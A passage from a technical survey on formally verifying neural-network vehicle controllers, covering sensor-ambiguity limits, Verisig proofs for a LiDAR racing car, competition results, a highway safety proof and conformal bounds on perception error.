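Wan and colleagues supply one, and credit Lin and Wonham with the case in which the states are fully indistinguishable. Their gate outputs a set $\hat A$ of admitted actions at each decision, and the controller may carry out only those. Take an action $a$ that is viable in state $x$ but not in state $x'$. In the example above, $a$ could be holding speed at 5.5 m/s, with $x$ the straight road and $x'$ the turn. Three quantities matter:

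- The false-admission risk $\alpha$ is the probability that, on the turn, the admitted set contains any action that is not viable.
- The refusal rate $\beta$ is the probability that, on the straight road, the gate refuses to let the car hold its speed, although this would be safe.
- The distinguishability $\delta$ is the total variation distance between what the gate receives on the two roads. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two roads give to any one event. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Someone guessing between two equally likely roads can be right at most $(1+\delta)/2$ of the time.

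The risk $\alpha$ covers the whole admitted set because a controller may propose several actions in turn. If a gate tests each proposal separately, with an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting it, a controller that proposes ten bad actions will get at least one accepted about 40% of the time.

The theorem is that

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

and the proof takes three steps.

1. On the turn, holding speed is not viable, so whenever the gate admits it there, a false admission occurs. Therefore $P_{x'}(a \in \hat A) \le \alpha$.
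2. Going from the turn to the straight road changes the probability of any event by at most $\delta$. Admitting $a$ is one such event, so $P_x(a \in \hat A) \le P_{x'}(a \in \hat A) + \delta \le \alpha + \delta$.
3. On the straight road, the gate admits $a$ with probability $1-\beta$. Therefore $1 - \beta \le \alpha + \delta$, which rearranges to the theorem.

The proof does not depend on how the gate works. The gate may be a neural network or a hand-written rule, and it may use randomness.

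Suppose a designer tolerates a false-admission risk of 1%. In the ambiguous region $\delta = 0$, so

$$\beta \ge 1 - 0.01 - 0 = 0.99$$

and on a straight road the gate must refuse to let the car hold its speed at least 99% of the time. If the readings differ a little, with $\delta = 0.3$, the refusal rate must still be at least $1 - 0.01 - 0.3 = 0.69$. To get both error rates down to 1%, the designer needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.98, which means readings that almost always reveal the road. A refusal is not a crash, though. With no rival behind, the car brakes and loses some time.

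More readings can increase $\delta$, but slowly when each one says little. Suppose the only difference between the roads is that one ray is 1 cm longer on one of them, and that the ray has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Wan and colleagues derive a bound for normally distributed errors, which here gives

$$\delta \le \frac{\sqrt{T}}{2} \times \frac{1\text{ cm}}{10\text{ cm}}$$

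after $T$ independent readings. After 100 readings $\delta$ is at most 0.5, and getting to 0.98 takes at least 385. At 40 scans a second that is almost ten seconds, during which the car covers 23 m at 2.4 m/s. If the difference is exactly zero, the bound stays at zero for any number of readings. Driving in a way that gives the sensor a better view helps only if some available manoeuvre makes the readings differ.

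The risk $\alpha$ applies to the turn alone, not to an average over all roads. A gate that always lets the car hold its speed therefore has $\alpha = 1$, no matter how rare turns are.

### Three ways out

Wan and colleagues list three ways to deal with the ambiguity.

The designer can exclude the dangerous case in advance. If the designer can show that the car never reaches the ambiguous region at a dangerous speed, or if the track has no sharp turns, the information set no longer contains the state that causes the conflict. Ivanov and colleagues' 2019 hallway excluded that state by having only one kind of corner. The safety claim then depends on the exclusion being true.

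Alternatively, the car can take a common viable action, if there is one, without finding out which road it is on. The racing car at 2.4 m/s does this when it drives straight down the middle, and so does the faster car when it brakes with nobody behind. But the action may be a poor one for the road the car is really on.

When the gate cannot certify any proposed action, it can hand over to a fallback that has been proven safe separately. Whether this avoids the empty intersection depends on how the designer counts actions. Wan and colleagues treat the fallback as a separate mode, outside the set of actions the controller may propose. They note that if it counted as an ordinary action and were viable in every possible state, the common viable set could never be empty. So the fallback still has to be safe on every road consistent with the car's sensor readings. An emergency stop meets that requirement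 on an empty track but not with the rival close behind, so the designer's only option is to keep the car out of that situation.

A designer could also deliberately accept some risk, and Wan and colleagues say their list is not complete for systems that do. The theorem rules out a gate that stays both safe and permissive by working out during the drive which of two indistinguishable roads the car is on.

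### What any controller can achieve with a given sensor

The theorem compares two states and one action. A designer choosing a sensor needs to know, more broadly, how well the best possible controller could perform with it on average across all the situations the vehicle will meet. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive an upper bound on this average performance. They score each outcome from 0 to 1. If a safe run scores 1 and a collision scores 0, the average score is the probability of a safe run.

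The bound for a single decision depends on two quantities. One is $R^{\perp}$, the best average score from an action chosen in advance, without looking at the sensor. The other is the mutual information $\mathbb{I}(o;s)$ between the reading $o$ and the state $s$, which measures how much a reading narrows down the state on average. The best achievable score $R^\star$ then satisfies

$$R^\star \le \max\{\,p : D(p \,\|\, R^{\perp}) \le \mathbb{I}(o;s)\,\}, \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

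where $D$ measures how far apart two success probabilities are. Majumdar and colleagues call the right-hand side of the inequality the task-relevant information potential of the sensor.

The proof takes any controller and replaces its readings with random ones that are independent of the true state. The controller now chooses blindly, so it scores at most $R^{\perp}$. It has lost only the connection between reading and state. Since processing a reading cannot create information, the gap between its real score and its blind score, measured by $D$, is at most $\mathbb{I}(o;s)$. The information in the sensor's readings therefore limits how far the score can rise above $R^{\perp}$.

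Suppose both roads are equally likely in the situation with the rival. A blind choice is right half the time, so $R^{\perp} = 0.5$, and the limit stays there if the readings carry no information about the road. Identifying the road with certainty takes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ units of information. A sensor that supplies 0.1 units, about a seventh of that, raises the limit to 0.72.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that had to get past six cylindrical obstacles placed at random about a metre in front of it. The robot took one depth reading and then chose one of ten prepared paths. In one comparison, the distance readings had a random error of 30 cm and each ray had a 5% chance of missing an obstacle. With five rays, the calculated upper limit on the probability of a collision-free run was 79%. They estimated this limit from random samples, so it holds with 95% confidence.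 A neural network using 50 rays avoided collisions in about 86% of runs, which no controller with five rays can match, however large its network or long its training.

They compared sensor ranges in the same way. A network with a 1.5 m sensor performed better than the limit for any controller with a 0.9 m sensor, which could barely reach the obstacles. This is good evidence that sensor range can limit safety regardless of the software, although the task was a single choice among ten paths rather than continuous driving.

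Sometimes a poor sensor hardly matters. In another of their examples, a robot starts on an unknown square of a short row that has a goal and a lava pit. Moving left once and then right twice takes it to the goal from any starting square, so it doesn't need to know where it is. This fixed sequence scores 3.425 over five steps. The calculated upper limit on the score with a sensor whose readings are pure noise is 3.5, about 2% higher.

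The limit can be much looser than that when the sensor is good. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) attribute much of the looseness to how the earlier bound measures information, which is based on the spread of states that would occur without feedback. A good controller keeps the vehicle close to its intended path, which leaves less variation for the sensor to measure, so the earlier bound overestimates the information the sensor can provide. Their version uses the fact that any controller with a low cost must keep the states concentrated. It calculates how much information the sensor could then provide and finds the one cost consistent with both.

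This bound applies to costs instead of scores, so it gives a minimum that no controller can get below. On a simple problem with a known optimum, the bound was over half the true minimum cost when the sensor error was about 20 times the random disturbance at each step, and over 80% when it was about 100 times. Pacelli and Theodorou also simulated a car following a figure of eight at constant speed, with a sensor for its position but not its heading. With a position error of 10 cm, the bound was only about 10% of the cost of a standard controller. The lowest achievable cost could be anywhere between those two figures, so the bound gives little indication of how much the standard controller could be improved. The version of the bound that ignores feedback was negative, so it placed no restriction on a cost that cannot be negative.

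The information bound would be useless for the racing car as Ivanov and colleagues model it. Their rays have no error, so a scan gives the car's sideways position exactly. This counts as unlimited information and raises the bound to 1, even though none of it concerns the hidden turn. To get a useful bound, an analyst would have to hold the car's position fixed and treat the road layout as the only unknown. The common viable set avoids the problem because it depends only on which states fit the readings.

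Both bounds also require a lot of prior knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues need a sensor model that gives the probability of every reading in every state, a known distribution of situations and a finite list of actions. For tasks with several decisions, their method goes through every sequence of actions, which makes it impractical for long drives. Pacelli and Theodorou allow continuous steering and unbounded costs, but they assume that the sensor's errors are normally distributed, which excludes cases where a LiDAR ray misses a wall altogether. If the sensor model is wrong, the calculated limit may be wrong too. Even a correct limit is only an upper bound, so a limit of 0.99 does not show that any controller can reach it.

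## Proving a controller safe even when it misreads the road

The limits that Wan, Majumdar and their colleagues derived apply to every controller that uses a given sensor. Proving that one particular controller is safe requires tracing its behavior through every situation it can get into, including those in which it mistakes a turn for a straight road. Ivanov and colleagues did this in 2021 for the racing car with the 5 m LiDAR. Their group's 2019 study had dealt with a much simpler hallway, and the difficulties there explain why the later proof is structured as it is.

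### How rays multiply the work

The formula for a ray's reading depends on which wall the ray hits. Suppose the car is in the middle of the hallway, pointing straight along it towards a right turn. A ray at angle $\psi$ to the right of the heading then reads, in metres,

$$o = \begin{cases} 0.75/\sin\psi & \text{if it hits the right-hand wall before the corner} \\ \min(d/\cos\psi,\ 5) & \text{if it passes the corner} \end{cases}$$

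where $d$ is the distance to the facing wall.

A proof works with a whole set of positions. If the ray passes the corner from some of them and not from others, both lines of the formula apply, and the verifier has to split the set and follow each part separately. The parts can split again when another ray reaches the corner, and near a turn a ray might hit any of four walls, so the effort grows exponentially with the number of rays.

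Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, divided the floor plan in advance into pieces small enough that a single simple formula gives all the LiDAR readings within each piece. They then worked out which pieces the robot could move between. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of lasers. To keep the formulas simple, they assumed that the LiDAR always points in the same direction, which rules out a sensor fixed to a car that turns.

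Ivanov and colleagues allowed the sensor to turn with the car and did the splitting during the proof, using a tool called Verisig. Verisig treats the neural network as if it were another physical process. The artificial neurons in these networks use the smooth function tanh, which solves a simple differential equation. If $y$ starts at 0 and changes according to

$$\dot y = x(1-y^2)$$

then after one unit of time $y = \tanh x$, which is the neuron's output for an input $x$. Verisig rewrites the network as a system of this kind and joins it to the equations for the car and the LiDAR. The result is a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a ray moving from one wall to another. A second program, Flow*, then computes the reachable sets with Taylor models.

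In the 2019 study, the researchers cut the 20 cm strip of starting positions into 0.5 cm slices and ran a separate proof for each, using thinner slices where a proof failed. Of the twelve controllers that used 21 rays, Verisig verified seven, ran out of time on four and crashed on one.

With 41 rays, the tool succeeded on one of the two controllers, averaging 3.3 hours per slice, but the proof had gaps because the researchers stopped 2 of the 100 slices that were still unfinished after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it did not finish verifying either controller. Ivanov and colleagues put the tool's limit at around 40 rays, compared with 1,081 in the full scan.

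Computing sets through the networks took only about a tenth of the verification time, and the rest went on the car and the LiDAR geometry. A larger network could be quicker to verify. One with 128 neurons per layer took about an hour per slice, while one with 64 took more than two hours. The researchers suggest that a large network whose output changes smoothly may be easier to analyze than a small one that reacts sharply to its inputs.

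These proofs covered seven seconds of driving around one known corner. A lap of an unknown track needed a different structure.

### Proving one segment at a time

The five segment types in the 2021 study can form almost ten million different ten-segment sequences, so checking tracks one by one is impractical. Ivanov and colleagues borrowed a method from proofs about computer programs. If a programmer can show that each block of code, when it starts in an acceptable condition, finishes in a condition that is acceptable to the next block, then the blocks can run in any order.

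For the car, each type of segment has a pre-region, which contains the states in which the car may enter it, and a post-region, which contains the states in which the car must leave it. The proof depends on two verification conditions:

- **Mode safety and progress.** From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall, and does not leave the segment anywhere else on the way.
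- **Switching safety.** Every state in a post-region is also in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

Checking the first condition requires reachable sets and takes almost all the computation, while checking the second requires only a change of coordinates. For example, the post-region of the 90-degree right turn runs from 8 to 8.24 m in one direction and from 5.67 to 5.75 m in the other. The wall ahead of the car before the turn, at 6.5 m, is the left wall of the next segment, which begins at 8 m. In the next segment's coordinates, the car is therefore 0.75 to 0.83 m from the left wall and 0 to 0.24 m into the segment, which are exactly the limits of the pre-region.

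The safety of a whole drive follows by induction. The car starts in a pre-region. The first condition guarantees that it reaches the end of the segment safely, and the second guarantees that it is then in a pre-region again, whatever the next segment is. The same reasoning applies to every later segment. It also follows that the car keeps completing segments, a property called liveness, so it cannot stay safe by circling forever.

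This structure also keeps the computed sets from growing without limit. When every segment starts from the same pre-region, the overestimate that builds up during one turn does not carry over into the next.

The sensor's short range makes the method simpler. A car still in the segment before a turn is too far away for the turn to change any of its 21 readings. The readings depend only on the segment the car is in, so the researchers could verify each type of segment separately. With a 10 m range, the proof for each segment would have to consider every segment that might follow. The drawback of the short range is that it also creates the ambiguous region at the start of a turn.

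### Guessing the type of segment

Ivanov and colleagues trained two steering networks, one for 90-degree right turns and one for 120-degree right turns. For left turns, the software mirrors the readings, feeds them to the same networks and reverses the steering. On straights it uses the 90-degree network, which also keeps the car near the middle of a hallway. The training reward favoured staying in the middle after a turn, so that the car would enter the next segment in a suitable position. This worked less well after the sharper turns.

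The software also has to choose which network to use, and it has only the LiDAR readings to go on. This is the job of the mode predictor, which consists of six small networks. One of them, $\mu_p$, guesses the type of segment from a scan. The other five are exit detectors, one for each type. The exit detector $\mu_q$ outputs 1 if it judges that the car is no longer in a segment of type $q$, and 0 otherwise. At each step $k$ the current guess $q_k$ is

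$$q_k = \begin{cases} q_{k-1} & \text{if } \mu_{q_{k-1}}(o_k) = 0 \\ \mu_p(o_k) & \text{if } \mu_{q_{k-1}}(o_k) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The guess stays the same until its own exit detector rejects it, and then $\mu_p$ makes a new one. This gives the controller a form of memory, because the steering depends on the last guess as well as the current scan. A proof for one segment must therefore hold for every guess the car might carry over from the previous segment.

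The researchers trained each exit detector to output 0 on scans from its own type of segment and 1 on scans from the first 50 cm of the other types. This is impossible in places because the first 50 cm of a 90-degree turn are inside the ambiguous region, so the exit detector for straights would have to output both 0 and 1 for the same scan.

If the guess is "straight" but a turn lies ahead, the detector has to reject the guess once the turn comes into range. Its training examples don't guarantee this, because those from 90-degree turns all come from the first 50 cm, before the corner has changed any reading. Beyond that, the detector's response depends on how the network extrapolates. In the simulated laps, the guess was sometimes wrong far from a turn and eventually became right, but a few laps cannot show that this always happens in time.

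### Why a wrong guess does not break the proof

The mode predictor is not always right at the start of a turn. A proof that assumes it is always right, and verifies each steering network only on its own type of segment, would therefore not apply to a real drive.

Ivanov and colleagues make no such assumption. Their first verification condition concerns one type of segment at a time, but it applies to the complete controller, including the mode predictor and all the steering networks it might select. For a sharp right turn, the proof runs roughly as follows:

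1. The car enters the segment. Its readings match a straight hallway, so the mode predictor may well output "straight", and the 90-degree network steers.
2. The car drives down the hallway under that network. The verifier computes where it could be after each step.
3. The turn changes some of the readings. For some of the possible positions the mode predictor may switch to "sharp right" at once, and for others it may do so a step or two later. The verifier splits the set and follows both cases, each with its own steering network.
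4. In every case the car has to reach the post-region without touching a wall. If it switches too late in even one of them, the proof fails.

This proof doesn't measure the mode predictor's accuracy. A predictor that is wrong for the first metre of every turn could pass, and one that is nearly always right could fail because of a single late correction near the corner. Some mistakes are also harmless. The software uses the same network for straights and 90-degree turns, so confusing the two changes, at most, whether the software mirrors the readings.

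Driving down the middle is a common viable action until the turn comes into range. The proof shows that this controller stays close enough to the middle despite its wrong guesses, and that it changes its behaviour soon enough once the turn is in range.

### Finding the pre-regions and post-regions

A small pre-region makes the first condition easier to prove because there are fewer starting states to cover, but the second condition requires it to contain every state in which the car might leave the previous segment. Choosing suitable regions by hand is difficult, so Ivanov and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds them from simulated runs.

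Each region is a box with lower and upper limits on position, heading and speed. The algorithm collects two kinds of example. An unsafe example is a starting state from which the simulated car crashes, so the pre-region must exclude it. An implication example is a pair of states in which the first leads to the second, so if one box contains the first state, the next box must contain the second.

Suppose the first candidate pre-region is a box containing only cars 0.75 m from the left wall (the figures here are invented). In a simulated run, such a car leaves the turn 0.79 m from the wall, so the box has to grow to include 0.79 m. A car that starts there leaves at 0.82 m, and the box grows again. The search continues until the cars in all the examples stay inside the boxes. It fails if a box has to include a state from which the car crashes. The algorithm always stops for a given collection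 of examples, because the boxes only ever grow and each example can force a box to grow only once.

The result is the smallest set of boxes that agrees with the examples. Simulated runs might miss a starting state from which the car ends up outside its post-region, so Verisig still has to check the boxes. If the search or the verification failed, the researchers changed the training reward or the initial boxes and tried again. They needed three or four attempts to get a controller they could verify.

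### Long straights and late decisions

A straight may have any length above a minimum, so a proof over a fixed driving time can't cover every straight. Ivanov and colleagues therefore used a second induction, along the hallway. They chose a small set of sideways positions and headings, and proved that a car from the pre-region enters this set before the shortest possible straight could end. They then proved that a car starting in the set returns to it after a certain number of steps. During those steps, the car moves forward and stays within the positions and headings that the post-region allows. Repeating the second argument covers a straight of any length, so the car leaves the hallway in an acceptable state wherever the hallway ends.

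The car may leave the small set between visits, so a drift that the controller soon corrects does not make the proof fail. The readings in a straight hallway do not depend on the car's position along its length, so checking the second argument from a single starting point was enough. This check took about two and a half minutes.

A complication that takes more work to handle is that the controller acts only ten times a second. The car can cross into a new segment just after a decision and travel up to 24 cm before the next one. To allow for this, the researchers extended the pre-region by about 25 cm along the hallway, so that the first decision in a segment can come anywhere in that stretch.

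Without the extension, each turn required 20 proofs, one for each half-centimetre slice across the hallway. With it, the verifier also had to cut the region into 50 slices lengthwise, for a total of 1,000 proofs per turn. Each proof was also harder, because the car's distance along the hallway determines when each ray passes the corner.

### What the proof took

Verisig completed the proof for all five types of segment. The table gives the average number of branches (the separate cases created by splitting) and the average time per instance across the 1,000 instances. For comparison, it also gives the time for the simpler version without the sampling delay.

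| Turn | Branches per instance | Hours per instance | Hours per instance, no sampling delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 8.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 90 degrees left | 6.8 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 120 degrees right | 12.2 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| 120 degrees left | 14.6 | 11.4 | 2.9 |

Some instances had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. Sharper turns are harder to verify because they open onto a larger space with more walls for each ray to hit, and because the car must steer more abruptly. Left and right turns are mirror images, but they need separate proofs because the mode predictor does not treat them symmetrically.

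The averages add up to about 36,500 hours of computing for the four turns, or roughly four years on a single processor core. On the researchers' 80-core machine, this would take at least 19 days. Without the sampling delay, the total would be about 208 hours. The neural networks again account for little of this time, about 5%.

Ivanov and colleagues also verified a version of the car whose controller is given the segment type and the car's true position and heading relative to the segment. Comparing the two versions might seem to show how much of a disadvantage limited sensing is.

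| | LiDAR version | Full-state version |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed distance from the left wall at entry | 0.75–0.83 m | 0.60–0.90 m |
| Allowed range of headings at entry | 0.36° | 0.57° |
| Neurons per layer in the steering networks | 64 | 16 |
| Segment type | guessed from the scan | given |
| Instances per turn | 1,000 | 24 |
| Size of each slice | 0.5 × 0.5 cm | 5 × 6 cm |
| Average time, 90-degree right turn | 5.8 hours | 4.3 minutes |

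The full-state car may enter anywhere within a 30 cm range, nearly four times as wide as the LiDAR car's, and its proof takes thousands of times less computation. Ambiguity between roads is only one possible reason for these differences. The full-state networks are also much smaller, were trained with different rewards, and don't rely on rays that could hit one wall or another. A controller that received both the LiDAR scan and the segment type would help separate these effects, but the study did not include one.

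The width of the pre-region is also a poor measure of how much error the car can tolerate, because the algorithm looks for the smallest boxes that agree with its examples. The LiDAR car has to be able to start from anywhere in the 8 cm range, but it might also be safe from a wider range that nobody tried to verify.

### What the proof assumes

The car can drive forever on any sequence of segments, but each segment has to match one of the five shapes exactly. A hallway 1.6 m wide or a 100-degree turn would need a new proof. The track has no other cars or obstacles.

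The throttle is fixed, and at a higher speed the same controller might correct its guess too late. Like the 2019 proof, this proof assumes exact LiDAR readings, so it does not cover a run in which even one reading is wrong.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Developers of verification tools compare them every year on shared problems in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP, which has a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had five tools and 12 problems. In one problem, a cruise controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified that the controller does this in about three seconds of computation. Across 23 variants of the 12 problems, CORA proved 14 safe or successful,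 found violations in 7 and could not decide 2. One of the proofs covered a smaller set of starting states than the problem specified.

None of the 12 problems involves LiDAR or a camera. The cruise controller, for instance, receives the exact distance to the car ahead and the exact difference in speed. The short times therefore do not show that a tool could handle the racing car, where most of the effort goes into the sensor model. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which four tools worked on the same 12 problems.

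Two results from the 2025 round bear on the racing car, and the first concerns training. In one problem, a robot drives around an obstacle using either of two controllers. CORA needed 423 seconds to verify the controller with standard training, but only two seconds to verify the other. The second controller's developers had trained it on sets of slightly disturbed states to make it less sensitive. The difference in verification time supports the earlier finding that smoothness can matter more than size.

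The tool immrax treats the controller as if it reacted continuously rather than at fixed intervals. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this made its results differ from those of other tools on two problems. Sampling delay can therefore affect the answer as well as the computing time.

Geng and colleagues returned to a one-tenth-scale car with a 21-ray LiDAR. From each scan, a neural network estimates the car's distance from a reference path and the difference between the car's heading and the path's, and a particle filter refines these estimates. In the safety analysis, a statistical limit on the estimates' error replaces the exact ray formulas. Some splitting remains because the controller acts differently depending on which side of the path it estimates the car to be on, so the verifier has to follow both cases whenever the car might be on either side. The task is a single turn,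 so the car does not have to handle an unknown sequence of roads.

Controllers that use cameras are harder to verify because no formula gives the image that a camera will record from a given position. Researchers replace the camera with a second neural network that generates an image from the car's state, and then verify the two networks together. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses sets of images, defined by a learned, compressed description, to test a network that steers a simulated car. For proofs about the whole control loop, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. This makes the analysis easier but leaves out the differences that lighting or weather would cause.

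In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use an image generator that takes the state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each within a stated range. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges. Their program starts with the method that needs the least computation, which is to look for crashes by simulation. It then computes the sets of states the system can reach from the start. If neither step finds a crash or proves the controller safe, the program splits the sets into smaller pieces, analyzes several time steps at once, or works backwards from the crash states.

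On an emergency braking task with greyscale images, the best earlier tool left 38% of the starting states undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them with the same image generator. On the colour version, which had no previously reported results, they decided over 80% with their own generator. The decided states include those where the program found a crash, so these figures do not give the share of states that are safe. The results apply to a real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera would record. Akinwande and colleagues describe verification of camera-based controllers as still "largely open".

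### A highway proof that starts from the traffic

Another approach leaves out the sensor and starts from the cars' positions and speeds. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models two cars in one lane of a highway. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a logical argument. The controlled car makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, within known limits.

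When the controlled car is behind, the central condition is that it would still stop short of the other car if both braked:

$$x_{\text{own}} + \frac{v_{\text{own}}^2}{2b} + L < x_{\text{other}} + \frac{v_{\text{other}}^2}{2B}$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are position and speed, $L$ is the length of a car, $b$ is the minimum braking guaranteed for the controlled car, and $B$ is the maximum braking of the other car. If both cars are doing 30 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s² and $B = 8$ m/s², the controlled car needs 90 m to stop and the other needs about 56 m, so their positions must differ by more than 34 m plus the length of a car. To keep its speed for the time $T$ until the next decision, the controlled car also needs room for the distance it will cover in that time, which is 15 m if $T$ is half a second. If there is too little room, it must brake.

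Prebet and colleagues proved that if a car starts in a state satisfying the condition and follows this rule, it never hits the other car, however long the trip. The proof uses symbols instead of numbers for reaction time, speed limit and braking strength, so it holds for any values of these. The racing proof, by contrast, applies to one car at one speed in hallways of fixed dimensions.

They then checked whether trained networks follow the rule. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the first network's choice breaks it. Simulations that started from examples in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Other cars had rarely braked hard in the training simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

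The researchers trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front. The verifier still found 11,059 regions in which the network breaks the rule, and simulations from those regions led to 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked. A few dozen of these crashes were partly due to the simulator's coarse time steps, since braking did not prevent them either. Prebet and colleagues therefore proved the safety of the rule and of any controller that obeys it, but neither of the two networks does.

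Both the rule and the networks take the other car's position and speed as inputs, so the proof assumes that onboard sensors have measured them. Two traffic situations that look the same to a short-range sensor are different states in this model, and the controller may respond differently to each. The racing proof includes the step from state to sensor reading, so it can handle a controller that mistakes one road for another. To apply the highway rule with a short-range sensor, a designer would have to decide what position and speed to assume for a car the sensor has not detected.

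## Accounting for sensor errors that the model leaves out

The racing proofs assume exact LiDAR readings, and the highway proof assumes exact positions and speeds, but real sensors provide neither. Ivanov and colleagues learned how much sensor errors matter when they drove the controllers from their 2019 study in a real hallway.

### Trials in a real hallway

The hallway had the same dimensions as the one in the proofs. Each of the twelve controllers made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. Six controllers were trained with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and six with TD3, a variant designed to make training more stable. The table shows how many runs out of ten each controller finished without hitting a wall.

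| Training algorithm | Neurons per layer | Surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 9, 9, 10 | 0, 2, 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 10, 7, 9 | 8, 4, 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | 8, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |

With the surfaces covered, every controller finished between seven and ten runs safely, for a total of 109 out of 120. In the unmodified hallway, each controller finished between zero and nine runs safely, and the total fell to 76. Nearly all the extra crashes came from the DDPG controllers, whose safe runs fell from 54 to 22 out of 60, while those of the TD3 controllers fell from 55 to 54.

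The extra crashes came from reflected rays, which the sensor records as 5 m, as if there were open space. This error is especially misleading here because a real corner can also first appear as a jump to 5 m. A reflection off the right-hand wall can look like the opening of a right turn, and a reflection off the facing wall can hide the end of the hallway after it has come into range. Two roads can then look the same well past the point where an ideal sensor would distinguish them.

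Of the seven controllers that Verisig had verified, five each finished nine runs safely in the unmodified hallway, one finished two, and one finished none. The proofs for the two worst performers had succeeded only after the researchers cut the starting positions into 2 mm slices, whereas 5 mm slices were enough for the other five. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that controllers that need thinner slices may be more sensitive to small changes in their input, but seven controllers are too few to establish the connection.

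The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays at random around the turn. Four controllers that had finished 0, 4, 9 and 9 real runs safely were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs. However, the researchers could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays.

### Measuring the error instead of modelling it

A sensor model that traces each ray to the nearest wall cannot easily account for reflections, as Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out. Their alternative leaves the rays out of the proof. A neural network turns the scan into an estimate $y$ of something the controller needs, such as the car's distance from the centre line, and the proof uses only

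$$y = g(z) + v$$

where $g(z)$ is the true value in state $z$ and $v$ is the error, whatever its cause. If $v$ has a known limit, the verifier can compute reachable sets without knowing how the error arose. The earlier example of a car that halves its measured offset used such a limit, 2 cm, and simply assumed it.

No amount of testing can establish the largest error that could ever occur. Conformal prediction instead uses recorded errors to find a limit that will hold for a new drive with a chosen probability. Suppose a car makes nine test drives and the largest error in each, in centimetres and sorted by size, is

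$$1.2,\quad 1.5,\quad 1.9,\quad 2.0,\quad 2.4,\quad 2.7,\quad 3.1,\quad 4.0,\quad 7.5$$

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the rule. With $K$ recorded errors and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, the limit is the $p$-th smallest error, where

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a limit that holds with 80% probability, $p = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the limit is 4.0 cm.

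If the new drive arises in the same way as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the eighth-smallest old error only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of two in ten. This holds regardless of how the network works or how the errors are distributed.

For 90%, the limit rises to 7.5 cm. For 95%, the limit would be the tenth smallest of nine numbers, which doesn't exist, so there is no finite limit. A finite 95% limit requires at least 19 drives, and a finite 99.9% limit requires at least 999.

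Each drive supplies only one number because errors a tenth of a second apart tend to be similar and don't count as separate evidence. But a large error at one moment then sets the limit for the whole drive. A designer could calculate a separate limit for each time step, but would then have to divide the failure probability among the steps. With 50 steps and a 5% total, each step gets 0.1%, which again requires at least 999 drives and tends to produce very loose limits. More recent time-based methods weight the steps so that the limit can vary during the drive without this division.

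### Separate limits for different parts of the track

Errors often depend more on where the car is than on how long it has been driving. Waite and colleagues therefore gave each region of the state space its own error limit. They tested this on the "mountain car", a standard problem in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. Geng and colleagues then applied an improved version to the racing car.

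They simulated 4,000 five-second drives around one corner. The errors in the estimates were concentrated near the corner, so a single limit for the whole track would have been too loose in the hallway. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the floor plan into rectangular regions $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and give each a share $\alpha_i$ of the tolerated 5% failure probability.
2. For each region, take the largest error in each drive while the car was inside it, and apply the conformal rule to get a limit $\eta_i$. In a new drive, this limit fails with probability at most $\alpha_i$.
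3. Add up the shares. The probability that any limit fails during the drive is at most $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M = 5\%$.
4. Compute reachable sets, allowing the estimate to be wrong by up to $\eta_i$ whenever the car is in region $S_i$.

The shares need not be equal. Allowing more failures in a region with large errors can lower its limit considerably, while allowing fewer in a region with small errors raises its limit only slightly. A search program chose the boundaries and shares, prioritizing places where the car spends a lot of time and the early part of the drive, because early uncertainty keeps growing in the later sets. The researchers used 1,000 drives for this search, another 1,000 to calculate the limits and the remaining 2,000 for testing. Using the same drives for both the search and the limits could have made the limits too small.

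Step 4 produces many branches because the controller always steers 15 degrees to one side or the other. When there are more than 300 branches, the program groups those that are close together and encloses each group in one larger set. This can't hide a crash, because the larger set contains everything in the group, but it may add states the car could never reach.

| Maximum branches | Verified distance from the wall | Computing time |
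|---|---|---|
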